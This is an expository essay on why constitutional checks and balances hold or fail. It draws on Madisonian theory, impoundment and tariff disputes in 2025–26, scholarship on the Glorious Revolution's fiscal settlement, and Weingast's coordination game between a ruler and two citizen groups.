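Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors who are much more comfortable with a strong presidency, accept that Congress and the courts restrain it only weakly. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that Congress is too slow and too poorly informed to control a modern executive, that judges defer to the president in emergencies, and that the laws passed in the 1970s to limit the presidency have mostly failed. They think the president is still restrained by elections and public opinion, more than by Congress.

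On their account, a president needs people to believe him. If voters suspect he is inventing a threat to gain power, they will oppose even measures that a real threat requires. A president who wants support therefore has a reason to accept limits that a dishonest one would avoid, such as sharing information or appointing members of the other party. In 1940, for example, with war approaching, Roosevelt chose Republicans to run the War and Navy departments.

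This explains well why presidents care about their popularity, but it is less convincing as a replacement for checks and balances. A second-term president cannot run again, although he may still care about his party and his reputation. Voters learn about abuses partly from congressional hearings and lawsuits, so weakening Congress and the courts weakens public opinion as well. Public opinion also offers no protection against the unjust majority that worried Madison. Finally, elections can constrain a president only if somebody makes sure that they take place and that the loser leaves office.

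Voters may not punish constitutional violations even when they know about them. Levinson cites the legal scholar John Hart Ely's remark that voters seldom get excited about the separation of powers. Voters also often forgive violations by their own side. Bednar's study of federal systems, *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government* (2002), finds weaknesses in both of Madison's main controls. Elections can fail to discipline the national government, and its branches sometimes put aside their quarrels to compete with the states.

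### Why the structure survives

Levinson divides Madison's problem into two conditions. Officials must have the right incentives, which he calls incentive compatibility, and the arrangements that give them power must last, which he calls institutional stability. He thinks American practice does badly on the first but fairly well on the second. Members of Congress give its power away, but Congress still has two chambers, elections still follow the same calendar, and bills still go to the president for signature.

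Part of the explanation is coordination, which protects Congress as it protects any settled constitution. Levinson also points to reciprocity. A party that expects to lose power eventually has a reason to leave independent courts alone if the other party does the same. This works best when both parties care about the future and can tell when the other has cheated.

People also invest in the institutions they have. A lobbyist spends twenty years learning how Senate committees work, and a civil rights group hires lawyers and builds a reputation with judges. Much of that effort would be worthless under a different system, so both will defend the current one. An institution can also create supporters, because groups that gain money or influence from it then fight to keep it.

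Levinson suggests that these forces protect structures better than particular rights. The Senate will decide thousands of questions, so a group that loses on one can hope to win on others. A right settles only one question, so a group that dislikes the answer has less reason to put up with it. He offers this explanation tentatively and says it needs much more work.

The slave states' behavior partly supports him. In 1861 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have barred it forever from abolishing slavery in any state. Southerners dismissed this written promise, whereas they had relied for decades on their veto in the Senate. But Levinson also reports that they had been much more receptive to an earlier package of supposedly unamendable guarantees, one of which would have protected slavery in the southern territories. Evidently they cared about the content of a promise as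 well as its form.

Courts need political support too. After Jefferson's party won the election of 1800, it repealed a law that had created new judgeships for its opponents, and it began impeaching hostile judges. Jefferson, Andrew Jackson, Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt all said they were willing to defy the Supreme Court, and some of them did defy it.

Material interest may not be the whole explanation. Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replies to Levinson that some officials obey because they feel morally obliged to accept the community's judgment about the public good. Such an official has a reason not to break the rules even if nobody would catch him. It is hard to measure how common this is, because an official who obeys from conscience and one who obeys from fear usually behave alike until the fear goes away.

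### Why voters might remove the checks

Large majorities approved new constitutions that strengthened the president in Venezuela in 1999, Ecuador in 2008 and Bolivia in 2009, although the discussion so far has assumed that voters want politicians restrained. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik, in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013), argue that such voters need not be confused or deceived. Checks reduce what a president can take for himself, but this may make him cheaper for a rich elite to bribe.

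An example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. Taxes on the elite raise 60 for the poorer majority. Without checks, the president keeps 16 and the voters receive 44. With working checks, the voters receive all 60.

The elite would now like to bribe the president to cut its taxes by 30. He shares some of his voters' interests, so betraying them makes him worse off. Suppose that this loss is 3 and that he values money at its square root, so each extra unit means less to him as he gets richer. A president with no money will accept a bribe of 9, since the square root of 9 is 3. A president who already has 16 values it at 4 and needs a total of 49, valued at 7, to make up for the same betrayal, so the bribe must be 33.

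The elite gains 30 from the tax cut, so it will pay a bribe of 9 but not one of 33. When there are checks and the bribe succeeds, the voters receive 30, less than the 44 they receive under an unchecked president who steals from them.

Voters may still prefer checks if bribery is unlikely. Let q be the probability that the elite is organized well enough to offer a bribe. With checks, voters expect 60 − 30q, which falls below 44 when q is above about 0.53. The published model likewise implies that voters are more likely to give up checks where the elite is better at influencing politicians outside elections, and where inequality makes redistribution more valuable to voters.

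The argument applies where bribery of this sort is a serious danger, and it leaves out much of what an unchecked president can do, such as taking more than voters expected or preventing them from restoring the checks later. In Venezuela, voters who accepted a stronger president in 1999 later had great difficulty removing his successor. Even so, the model identifies a problem for Madison's design, because the public, which he considered the primary control on government, can have a reason to vote against the auxiliary controls.

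### Withheld spending in 2025

The second Trump administration tested these ideas. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and he soon began withholding money that Congress had told the executive to spend.

Congress had strong means to resist. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for only 45 days of congressional session while it decides. If Congress does not agree, he must release it. If he refuses, the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, can sue him.

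The Republican majority mostly went along. In July 2025 Congress voted to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. Some Republicans resisted, and the Senate removed a $400 million cut to an AIDS program. The GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld money in several cases, including funds for electric vehicle chargers and for Head Start, a preschool program. The agency can sue over such withholding, but its head, Gene Dodaro, had not done so by the time his term ended in December. It had sued only once, in 1975.

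States, aid groups and other recipients of the money went to court instead. A federal judge in Rhode Island blocked a broad freeze on grants and found in February that the administration had not fully obeyed his order. In a separate case in March, the Supreme Court refused, five to four, to lift an order requiring payment of nearly $2 billion for foreign aid work that contractors and charities had already done. The administration had missed the judge's first deadline, and it then paid in stages.

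The larger test came at the end of August, when Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The fiscal year ended on September 30, so the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. Critics call this a pocket rescission. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said it broke the law, but Congress did not make the administration spend the money. A district judge ordered the administration to spend it. On September 26 the Supreme Court suspended his order for about $4 billion, over the dissent of three justices. The majority thought the 1974 act probably prevented the aid groups from bringing this kind of suit. The order was preliminary, and the Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal, but the fiscal year ended four days later, so the executive could keep the money from being spent without defying the Court.

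### Tariffs in 2025 and early 2026

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs. Trump began imposing them himself in February 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency but does not mention tariffs.

A few Republican senators joined the Democrats in April to pass a resolution ending the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, and in October the Senate passed three more resolutions against tariffs on Brazil, Canada and most of the world. Republican leaders in the House used procedural rules to block votes until February 2026, when enough of their own members rebelled. The House then voted 219 to 211 against the Canadian tariffs. It would have needed up to 290 votes to override a veto.

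Small importers, including a toy company and a wine business, had meanwhile sued, as had twelve states, all with Democratic attorneys general. They won in the lower courts, and on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 act does not authorize tariffs. Trump had appointed two of the justices in the majority, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. Their votes matched Madison's expectation that permanent tenure would free judges from dependence on those who chose them.

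The administration stopped collecting the emergency tariffs within days. On the day of the ruling, Trump ordered a new 10 percent tariff on most imports under a different law, the Trade Act of 1974. That law caps such tariffs at 15 percent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the new tariff was due to expire in late July. The Court had not said how importers would recover what they had already paid, and that dispute went back to the trade court.

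The importers and the aid groups both stood to lose a great deal of money, so motive does not explain why the importers succeeded where the aid groups largely failed. The importers had a clear right to sue over a tax they had paid, and their claim did not expire at the end of September. The aid groups depended on a law that gave its main remedy to an official of Congress, who did not use it.

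## Did the Glorious Revolution make the Crown's promises credible?

Congress's power over federal spending goes back to a long fight between the English Parliament and the Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603. The fight largely ended with the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Dutch prince William of Orange landed in England with an army, King James II fled to France, and Parliament gave the throne jointly to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter.

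North and Weingast argue that the settlement after the Revolution let the English government make promises that people with money could believe. Their account is probably the best-known historical case for a self-enforcing constitution, and scholars have attacked nearly every part of it. They claim that a king could no longer break his agreements alone, that lenders trusted the state more as a result, and that the economy grew because property was safer. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

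### Loans that lenders could not refuse

The early Stuart kings were supposed to run the government on their own income from Crown lands, customs duties and feudal rights. Parliament granted extra taxes, mostly for wars. In 1617 James I received about £450,000 and spent £486,000. Kings covered such deficits partly by selling land, which reduced their income from rent and made later deficits larger. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the Crown lands. James sold another quarter, and his son Charles I sold the rest.

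The Stuarts also borrowed, mostly from people who could not safely refuse. In 1617 James raised £96,466 in London at 10 percent for one year. When the year ended, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, while the lenders renewed the loan each year under pressure. The Crown lowered the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the principal until 1628. It also broke the terms of its loans of 1604, 1611 and 1625. When Charles demanded another forced loan in 1626, the government jailed some of the leading people who refused and pressed others into service abroad. These loans came to resemble taxes, except that they did not require Parliament's consent.

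The Crown also cheated people who had not lent it money. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then created more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The Crown sold monopolies over established trades such as soap and starch, which could ruin existing manufacturers. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

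The ordinary courts ruled against such monopolies, and in 1624 Parliament passed a statute against them, but the king could get around both by issuing proclamations and having his own prerogative courts enforce them. The most important of these courts, the Star Chamber, combined legislative, executive and judicial powers, a combination Montesquieu later considered fatal to liberty. The king could also dismiss judges of the ordinary courts. James removed Chief Justice Edward Coke for ruling against the Crown, and Charles removed Chief Justice Randolph Crew.

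The hope of borrowing again gave a king some reason to repay, but it was weakest when war threatened his throne. It also mattered less to a king who found a new source of money. North and Weingast cite research by John Veitch showing that medieval rulers mostly honored their debts. But Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale.

Parliament made the problem worse before solving it, by offering the Stuarts taxes only if they accepted limits on their power. They refused, and the shortage of money drove them to seize more. The quarrel ended in a civil war, in which the Crown's lack of a standing army helped Parliament. The king's opponents executed Charles I in 1649 but could not make a republic last, and the monarchy returned in 1660. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than a million pounds of debt, in what historians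 call the Stop of the Exchequer.

The later Stuarts also tried to capture Parliament. They issued new charters to towns that elected members, which let them take the vote away from opponents. In the mid-1680s these towns elected 104 members, of whom only one belonged to the Whigs, the party most hostile to the king. James II might have escaped Parliament's control altogether if he had stopped there. Instead he turned on his own supporters, who joined the Whigs in removing him.

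### Why the new bargain might hold

After the Revolution, Parliament reestablished its exclusive right to raise taxes, reduced the Crown's independent income and began to audit what the government spent. The Star Chamber, which Parliament had abolished in 1641, did not come back. Judges now kept their posts during good behavior instead of at the king's pleasure. Because the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, the people whose money was at stake could block him through their representatives.

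Earlier kings had broken plenty of rules, so North and Weingast also had to explain why later kings obeyed the new ones. They give two reasons. First, the king's opponents had dethroned Charles I and James II within forty years, which made the threat of removal believable. Second, Parliament agreed to give the government enough tax revenue to fight the war against France that William badly wanted. In the ruler's calculation, the threat of removal raised L, the loss from a failed violation. The tax revenue lowered G, because a king who can pay his army lawfully gains less by seizing bullion.

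The Bank of England gave the government another reason to pay its lenders. In 1694 the government needed a further £1.2 million for the war and invited the lenders to form a company, the Bank, to manage the loan and pass on the interest. Investors took up the whole amount in about two weeks, although the organizers had feared that the loan might fail. The law barred the Bank from lending to the Crown without Parliament's consent. The Bank also needed the interest on its first loan to stay in business. James I had been able to cheat his lenders one at a time, but a government that stopped paying the Bank would soon ruin the institution it relied on for its next loan.

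Parliament also set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so the king no longer decided every year whether to pay. Some of these taxes brought in too little, and in 1698 the government created a separate fund to cover the shortfalls.

After defeating the king, Parliament might have begun to act as he had. North and Weingast do not think its members had nobler motives than the Stuarts, but they give several reasons why it did not. Only the Crown could propose spending, and only Parliament could approve it, for the purposes the Crown had proposed. A group that wanted public money for itself therefore needed the support of both, much as in the model by Persson, Roland and Tabellini in which one body proposes the total and another divides it. Independent courts protected property from Parliament as well as from the king. In the 1640s Parliament had also dismantled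 the administration that Charles I used to regulate trade, and many groups would have opposed rebuilding it.

Their remaining reason is that the Whigs drew support from merchants who disliked interference in business. This is less reassuring than the others because it depends on which party holds a majority, and another party might be more willing to interfere.

North and Weingast add that the settlement was neither a clear system of checks and balances nor a true separation of powers. Its designers worried much more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament. As the Crown weakened in the later eighteenth century, so did the checks on Parliament. By their count, the balance lasted well over sixty years, so it still held when Montesquieu published his idealized account of England in 1748.

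### Old rules and new ones

The economist Peter Murrell doubts that the laws passed after 1688 changed much. In *Design and evolution in institutional development* (2017), he checked whether each measure in the Bill of Rights of 1689 and the Act of Settlement of 1701 was new and whether it survived. Of the fifteen measures in the Bill of Rights, nine were not new and three slightly extended existing law. Parliament's control over taxation, for example, was centuries old. The three new measures banned Catholic monarchs, outlawed a type of church commission that James II had used, and required Parliament's consent for a standing army in peacetime.

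Five of the nine measures in the Act of Settlement were new, and four of those five did not survive. One of those four barred anyone with a paid post under the king from sitting in the House of Commons. Parliament weakened this rule within a few years. Otherwise, Britain could not have developed government by a prime minister and cabinet drawn from Parliament.

Murrell found that the clause protecting judges from dismissal was the only one in the two laws that was formally new, lasted, and had much to do with the government's economic promises. It added less than it seems to, because rulers had already appointed judges on the same terms in 57 of the previous 70 years. It also took effect only in 1714, and until 1761 a judge's appointment still ended when the monarch died. The clause never covered the Lord Chancellor, whose court handled a large share of property disputes.

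Murrell concludes that English institutions developed through long trial and error, and that the lawmakers of 1689 mostly wrote down what had already survived. This is strong evidence against the idea that a few designers produced credible government with two statutes. It is weaker evidence against a self-enforcing bargain, because an old rule can begin to bind when people have new reasons to obey it, and comparing texts cannot reveal that change. Kings had known for centuries that only Parliament could grant taxes, for example, yet the Stuarts kept looking for ways around the rule.

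In *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, Pincus and Robinson (2011) agree with North and Weingast that the Revolution was a critical change and that Parliament became sovereign. But they attribute this to a change in who actually held power rather than to new formal rules. Ministries formed by political parties began to set policy in place of the king's private advisers, and the Whigs, who dominated these ministries, had a program for modernizing the economy. On this view, the Revolution mattered economically by changing the government's aims rather than by making its promises credible.

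The political scientist Gary Cox argues that constitutional rules mattered, but thinks that both North and Weingast and many of their critics looked at the wrong ones. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), he points to three changes between 1689 and 1706.

Parliament stopped granting most taxes for life. Charles II and James II had both received the main customs duties for life, but Parliament granted them to William for successive terms of six months, six months, one year, four years and five years. The Bill of Rights made it illegal to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it. Montesquieu later recommended the same check, with taxes granted annually.

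Cox measures the change by estimating how much of a monarch's income Parliament could cut off, and how soon. A threat to stop a tax in eight years is weaker than a threat to stop it next year, so he discounts threats at 10 percent a year. William and Mary received about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox treats about £0.7 million as permanent. He assumes that Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year. Discounting that amount by one year, which means dividing it by 1.1, gives a threat worth £2 million, or 69 percent of their income. The same method gives 7 percent for James II.

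Parliament also gained a veto over new borrowing. A king who could borrow on his own could spend the money first, then leave Parliament to either raise taxes or let the lenders go unpaid. William resisted this veto until 1693, when he was desperate for war money and his customs duties were about to expire. Cox added up the loans authorized by the laws that granted money to the Crown. They came to about 5 percent of royal income a year under Charles II (from 1672) and James II, and 75 percent in the first years of William and Mary. War explains only part of the rise. The figure was still 46 percent in 1699 and 1700, after the war, and Charles II's war against the Dutch in the early 1670s had not raised it.

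The last change made ministers answerable to Parliament for what the Crown did. By convention, the king acted only on the advice of ministers, who took the blame. Parliament could then threaten to withhold money until the king dismissed a minister it objected to. Cox thinks this restrained the Crown much more than the threat of removing the king, which North and Weingast emphasize. Deposing a king risks civil war, and cutting off the army's pay risks defeat in a foreign war, so a king may doubt that Parliament will do either. Dismissing a minister is a small enough concession that Parliament can credibly insist on it.

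Dismissing a minister is a milder punishment than deposing a king, so it deters violations only if it is more likely. A king who would gain 10 from a violation and lose 90 if deposed holds back when the chance of being deposed is at least 0.1. A minister who would gain 10 and lose only 5 if dismissed holds back when the chance of dismissal is at least 0.67. Routine audits and yearly votes on money made dismissal much more likely than a revolution.

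Cox agrees with Pincus and Robinson more than it first appears. Both accounts give great weight to the replacement of courtiers who answered to the king with ministers who answered to Parliament. They differ on whether to call this a new constitutional rule. Most of it was never written down, so the answer depends partly on whether unwritten practices count as rules. Either way, the case that politics changed is strong. But much of Parliament's new strength came from William's need for money, and time-limited taxes would have done little to restrain a king with enough income of his own.

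### Did lenders trust the state more?

North and Weingast tested their argument mainly with government borrowing, because lenders risk their own money on what they think the government will do. Before 1688 the Crown borrowed only small amounts for short periods, at 6 to 30 percent interest. After the Revolution its debt grew enormously, while the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in 1731.

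| Year | Government debt | Nearest long-term loan | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | none | none |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 1694 (two loans) | 14% and 8% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 1697 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 1721 | 5% |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 1731 | 3% |

The government's debt rose from between 2 and 3 percent of national income in 1688 to about 40 percent in 1697. A borrower who suddenly wants much more money usually has to pay a higher interest rate. If the rate falls instead, lenders must have become more willing to lend, and North and Weingast attribute this to the government's new commitment to keep its promises.

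This reasoning compares England only with its own past, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the Revolution from other changes in European finance. In a working paper also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh compared British borrowing with borrowing in Holland, then a leading financial center. Britain's risk premium, the extra interest that lenders demand from a borrower they trust less, stayed high after 1688 and even rose in the following decades. Its interest rates fluctuated with wars and political crises for much of the eighteenth century. British and Dutch rates also moved together, so some of Britain's cheaper borrowing probably had causes common to both countries. Debt per person remained lower in Britain than in Holland for more than a century.

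Other governments borrowed cheaply without anything like the English settlement. Cox quotes the historian Stephan Epstein's figures for the early 1690s, when the English Crown paid 10 percent even on short-term loans. The Dutch Republic could borrow long-term at under 4 percent, absolutist France at 5 percent, and Habsburg Austria at 5 to 6 percent. Epstein attributed the later fall in English rates to England's late adoption of financial methods already normal on the continent.

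Cox replies that interest rates miss most of the effect. A lender who distrusts a king can demand a higher rate, but that makes default more tempting, so it is safer to lend him less and for a shorter time. If lenders behave like this, a king who becomes more trustworthy will mainly be able to borrow more, and his interest rate may not fall much. Also, nobody can observe the rate on a loan that lenders refuse to make. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693. By Cox's figures it had £1.2 million in 1695, £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715.

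He also answers Epstein. Continental kings could promise long-term repayment because they had broken their parliaments' power and could raise taxes themselves. English kings had not done this, so lenders had no reason to think that the king alone could find the money years later. England lacked an agreement between king and Parliament rather than financial skill. William already knew how long-term debt worked in the Dutch Republic, yet England had none until he accepted Parliament's terms.

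This is a good reply to the claim that nothing changed, but trust also seems to have grown slowly. Only a small part of the £8.4 million owed in 1695 was long-term funded debt. Murrell found that the share of government debt with no particular tax behind it fell most sharply in 1711 or 1712, more than twenty years after the Revolution. Cox notes that new borrowers often pay extra until lenders get to know them. This can explain a high rate in 1693 better than a high premium decades later.

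A formula from *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, a draft book chapter on English public finance, helps explain the delay. Let P be the chance that the government will be unable to rewrite a promise on its own. Let V₁ be what a lender expects to receive if the government has to keep to the terms, and V₂ what he expects if it can do as it likes. The most he should pay for the promise is:

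PV₁ + (1 − P)V₂

Suppose V₁ is 100 and V₂ is 40. If P rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the price rises from 52 to 88, which is the effect North and Weingast had in mind. But if the tax behind the loan will probably bring in only 60, V₁ falls to 60 and the price is only 56 even when P is 0.8, because the government may not have enough money to keep a promise it cannot rewrite.

Lenders in the 1690s could believe that Parliament was harder to corrupt than a king and still doubt that it would find the money to repay them. Several of the taxes behind the war loans brought in too little, and in 1696, during a severe shortage of coin, the Bank of England could not fully redeem its notes in cash. The same chapter quotes the historian Anne Murphy's judgment that by then people had less faith in Parliament's ability to honor its debts.

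Parliament could stop the king from repudiating a debt, as North and Weingast emphasize, but Cox concludes that no veto can prevent default when the tax set aside for a loan brings in less than the government owes. If the tax brings in only half, paying the lenders in full takes a new tax law, and the king, the Lords or the Commons can each prevent one by doing nothing. Giving more bodies a veto can therefore make default more likely, because each of them could also block the new tax.

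The political scientist David Stasavage made a broader version of this argument in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), which compares Britain with France. He argues that multiple veto points are neither necessary nor sufficient for credible borrowing, and that it matters more whether lenders belong to a coalition strong enough to govern. Landowners paid much of the tax that repaid the debt, so a legislature full of them might default however many chambers it had. Lenders were too few to control Parliament themselves, but they were safe because they belonged to the Whig party, whose other members were willing to protect the debt in return for their support on issues such as religious toleration.

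Stasavage found that the government could borrow more cheaply when the Whigs were firmly in power, especially after they gained lasting control in 1715. Whig control fits the timing of the fall in interest rates much better than the Revolution does. The timing is not conclusive evidence, because a long war with France had ended shortly before the Whigs took over, and Sussman and Yafeh's evidence suggests that peace also lowered rates. But Stasavage's account also explains why lenders' confidence could change with the majority in Parliament even when the constitution's veto points stayed the same.

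The Revolution therefore probably enabled England to borrow long-term, and the sums it borrowed are hard to explain without some increase in trust. Lenders seem to have waited to see whether the government could raise enough tax, survive its wars and keep a friendly party in office, since the settlement alone did not convince them that it was safe.

### Was private property safer?

A government can repay its lenders and still seize everyone else's property. North and Weingast saw the Crown's treatment of its lenders as one sign of a wider commitment to protect property. If they were right, investors should have accepted lower returns on private property after 1688, because people demand a higher return on assets the king might take.

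The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this in 1996. He collected returns from 1540 to 1837 on property held by charities, including farmland, houses, tithes and private bonds. As Murrell describes the study, Clark used regressions to compare returns before and after the Revolution, and in calm and turbulent periods. Returns did not fall noticeably after 1688. Seventeenth-century political upheavals also had little effect on them, so Clark concluded that private property had been fairly secure all along.

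Cox objects that a greedy king would probably not start by seizing charities' property, so it may have been unusually safe. This is reasonable, although charities' fields were not very different from neighboring ones. Cox himself accepts that most of the Stuarts' maneuvers did not directly threaten ordinary private property. He thinks they mainly attacked Parliament's rights, and that Parliament wanted judges to be independent so that kings could not win constitutional cases by dismissing them. This makes the Revolution less important to farmers than North and Weingast suggested.

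The Revolution had a clearer effect on projects that needed the government's permission, such as building a toll road or making a river navigable. Under the Stuarts, both the king and Parliament granted rights to undertake these projects. An investor had to worry that the king would later withdraw the grant or give a rival the same privilege, much as James I made his baronets' titles less valuable by selling more of them. After 1688 only Parliament could grant these rights, and it met every year.

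Cox cites the economic historian Dan Bogart, who compiled records of investment in English roads and rivers. About as much investment was completed in the fifteen years from 1695 to 1709 as in the eighty-five years before the Revolution. It also became easier to get laws through Parliament, as the share of all proposed laws that passed rose from 30 percent or less before the Revolution to 44 percent in the 1690s and 59 percent between 1701 and 1715.

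These improvements depended on Parliament's power to override owners as well as protect them. A new road or canal has to cross somebody's land, and Parliament could force the owner to sell. Murrell cites the historian Julian Hoppit, who thinks the important change after 1688 was the state's greater ability to transfer property, not greater security for those who had it. Parliament also created uncertainty for some businesses. Bogart found no surge in investment by the East India Company, apparently because each election could bring in a majority that wanted to change the company's privileges.

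### Did growth follow?

North and Weingast made more cautious claims about growth than many people who cite them. They admitted that figures on general economic activity were too sparse for a major test, so they pointed instead to the growth of private finance. Trading in one class of securities, for example, rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million a year in the early 1710s. They also conceded that England might have prospered under the Stuarts, but thought it would have done so more slowly.

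Murrell looked for a turning point in each of 58 data series, mostly covering 1640 to 1760. The series include wages, rents, prices, farm output, patents, books and taxes. For each one, he found the year that best divides it into two periods with different averages. If the Revolution had transformed English society, many of these turning points should have come soon after it. But half came before 1688, and only 18 came between 1688 and 1710, about as many as would be expected by chance.

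This test has limits. Many of the series measure similar things, such as the prices of wheat, bread and farm produce, and there is no strong reason to expect a Bill of Rights to change the price of bread. Growth rates also varied so much from year to year that the method could easily miss a real change. But the tax and revenue series did break upward, direct taxes in 1689, total government revenue in 1692 and indirect taxes in 1698. In Cox's figures, tax receipts averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700. The Revolution quickly changed how much money the English state could raise, but the rest of the economy shows no comparable jump.

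*When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), by Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, also places the start of growth before the Revolution. It estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity because they rose whenever plague made workers scarce, so the paper separates the effect of population from the effect of better production. It finds no lasting productivity growth before about 1600 and steady, modest growth afterward. The Revolution cannot have started this growth, which began almost ninety years earlier, but it may have helped it continue.

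North and Weingast's best argument for a large economic effect is about war. England borrowed on a scale France could not match, survived two long wars against it and became a leading power, while France came close to bankruptcy in the 1760s. This is good evidence that credible borrowing made the English state stronger, but it is less clear that it made the English people richer. Money lent to the government for warships could not also be invested in workshops, and North and Weingast themselves cite research by Jeffrey Williamson suggesting that British growth rose substantially only after the long series of wars with France ended.

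## Why would a ruler respect limits in Weingast's coordination game?

In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the Whigs with the help of the Tories, the party friendlier to the Crown. James II lost the throne after he turned on the Tories as well.

A ruler needs the support of some citizens to stay in power, but not all of them, so he can violate the rights of some as long as the others tolerate it. Weingast's 1997 game shows when the others have a reason to stop tolerating it.

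### One ruler and two groups

The players are a ruler, S (for sovereign), and two groups of citizens, A and B. S decides whether to commit a transgression, which means violating the rights of one or both groups. A and B then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group gives something up by challenging him, even if the challenge succeeds, and S loses power only if both groups challenge.

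The payoffs below are this text's own numbers, not Weingast's.

| What happens | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S respects everyone's rights | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| S transgresses against B and nobody challenges | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| S transgresses against B and only B challenges | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| S transgresses against B and only A challenges | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| S transgresses against B and both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

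Suppose S tries to take 3 from B, and each group that challenges S loses 1. If they play only once, A stays out, because it gets 8 by staying out and 7 by challenging, whatever B does. B knows this, so it gives in and gets 5, since challenging alone would leave it with 4. S then gets 4 instead of 1. The two groups end up with 13 between them, although they would have had 14 if both had challenged.

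S would run a greater risk by robbing both groups. Suppose he then gets 7 if he succeeds, while each group gets 5 if neither challenges, 7 if both do, and 4 if it challenges alone. A now has something to gain from joining B. If A thinks that B will challenge with probability q, challenging is worth 7q + 4(1 − q), which is at least the 5 it gets by giving in when q is at least 1/3. Both groups challenging is an equilibrium, but so is both giving in. S can avoid this risk by robbing only one group.

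*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a version of the game in which the victim loses 6 and the ruler gains only 3, because a transgression destroys half of what he takes. He then gives 1 to the other group. Despite this waste, the single-round game has no equilibrium in which the ruler respects everyone's rights. In equilibrium, he robs A, B, or both and meets no resistance. A promise from A to help B does not change the result if both groups care only about their own payoffs, because A would have no reason to keep it.

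### Why A might help B

Weingast's solution depends on the game being repeated. Suppose it continues indefinitely, and each group expects the other to challenge every transgression, whoever the victim is. If one group stays silent, this cooperation ends for good. The ruler, S, can then transgress against both groups in every later round, so group A gets 5 each time instead of 8.

Let δ be A's discount factor. Challenging costs A 1 now and saves it 3 in every later round. The later savings are worth 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ and so on, which adds up to 3δ/(1 − δ). A challenges when this is at least 1:

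3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/4

The savings are worth 0.75 at δ = 0.2, so A stays out, but they are worth 3 at δ = 0.5, so A challenges. With A's help, B gets 7 by challenging and only 5 by giving in, so it challenges too. S then expects 0 from transgressing and 1 from obeying, so he obeys, and neither group has to challenge him.

Groups A and B can defend each other's rights even if they despise each other, as long as each sees the other's rights as protection for its own. The threat to stop cooperating is also believable, because once each group expects the other to give in to the ruler, giving in is its own best choice.

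The calculation assumes that whoever replaces S will respect the limits. If A expects the next ruler to be just as bad, it has no reason to accept losses to remove this one.

### Paying A to stay out

The sovereign, S, can take from citizen group B and share the proceeds with group A. If A stays silent, it gains x now but loses y in each later round. A therefore challenges S when its discount factor δ, the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one, is at least x/(x + y).

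| What silence brings A | Silent: now, later | Challenging: now, later | A challenges if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loses 3 in every later round | 8, 5 | 7, 8 | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| The same, with one payment of 2 | 10, 5 | 7, 8 | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| The same, with a payment of 2 every round | 10, 7 | 7, 8 | δ ≥ 3/4 |
| S spares A and pays it 2 every round | 10, 10 | 7, 8 | never |

A single payment raises the discount factor required for resistance from 1/4 to 1/2. A permanent payment prevents resistance at any discount factor, provided that S also leaves A's rights alone. If A still loses 3 a round despite the payment, a sufficiently patient A will challenge. S still gains from making the permanent payment, because he keeps 2 of the 4 he gets from robbing B, and that 2 is twice what he gets from obeying.

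S may not need to pay A for its silence. If A is sure that S will rob only B, A gets 8 in every round by staying silent, but 7 now and 8 later by challenging S. A therefore has a reason to help B only if it fears that S will rob it next.

A therefore has to decide whether to trust S, who has just broken his promises to B. S has some reason to spare A, since robbing both groups would give both a reason to fight. But he could later turn on A and rob only that group, and B would have little reason to help. The Tories took a similar risk when they helped Charles II against the Whigs, and James II later turned against them.

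Rewards like these can be protected markets, government jobs or safety from prosecution. Cason and Mui cite an argument that Mobutu, the former ruler of Congo, used such tactics to pursue policies that greatly harmed his society without facing effective opposition.

Cason and Mui also object that Weingast considered only how repetition helps the citizens. A ruler can remember who resisted, so he might rob only B while A stays quiet and switch to robbing A if A challenges him. If A challenges him despite this threat and B doesn't join, A gets 7 in that round and may get 5 in each later round, whereas staying quiet would have earned it 8 in every round. Even if A hates to see B robbed, it may decide that the risk is too great.

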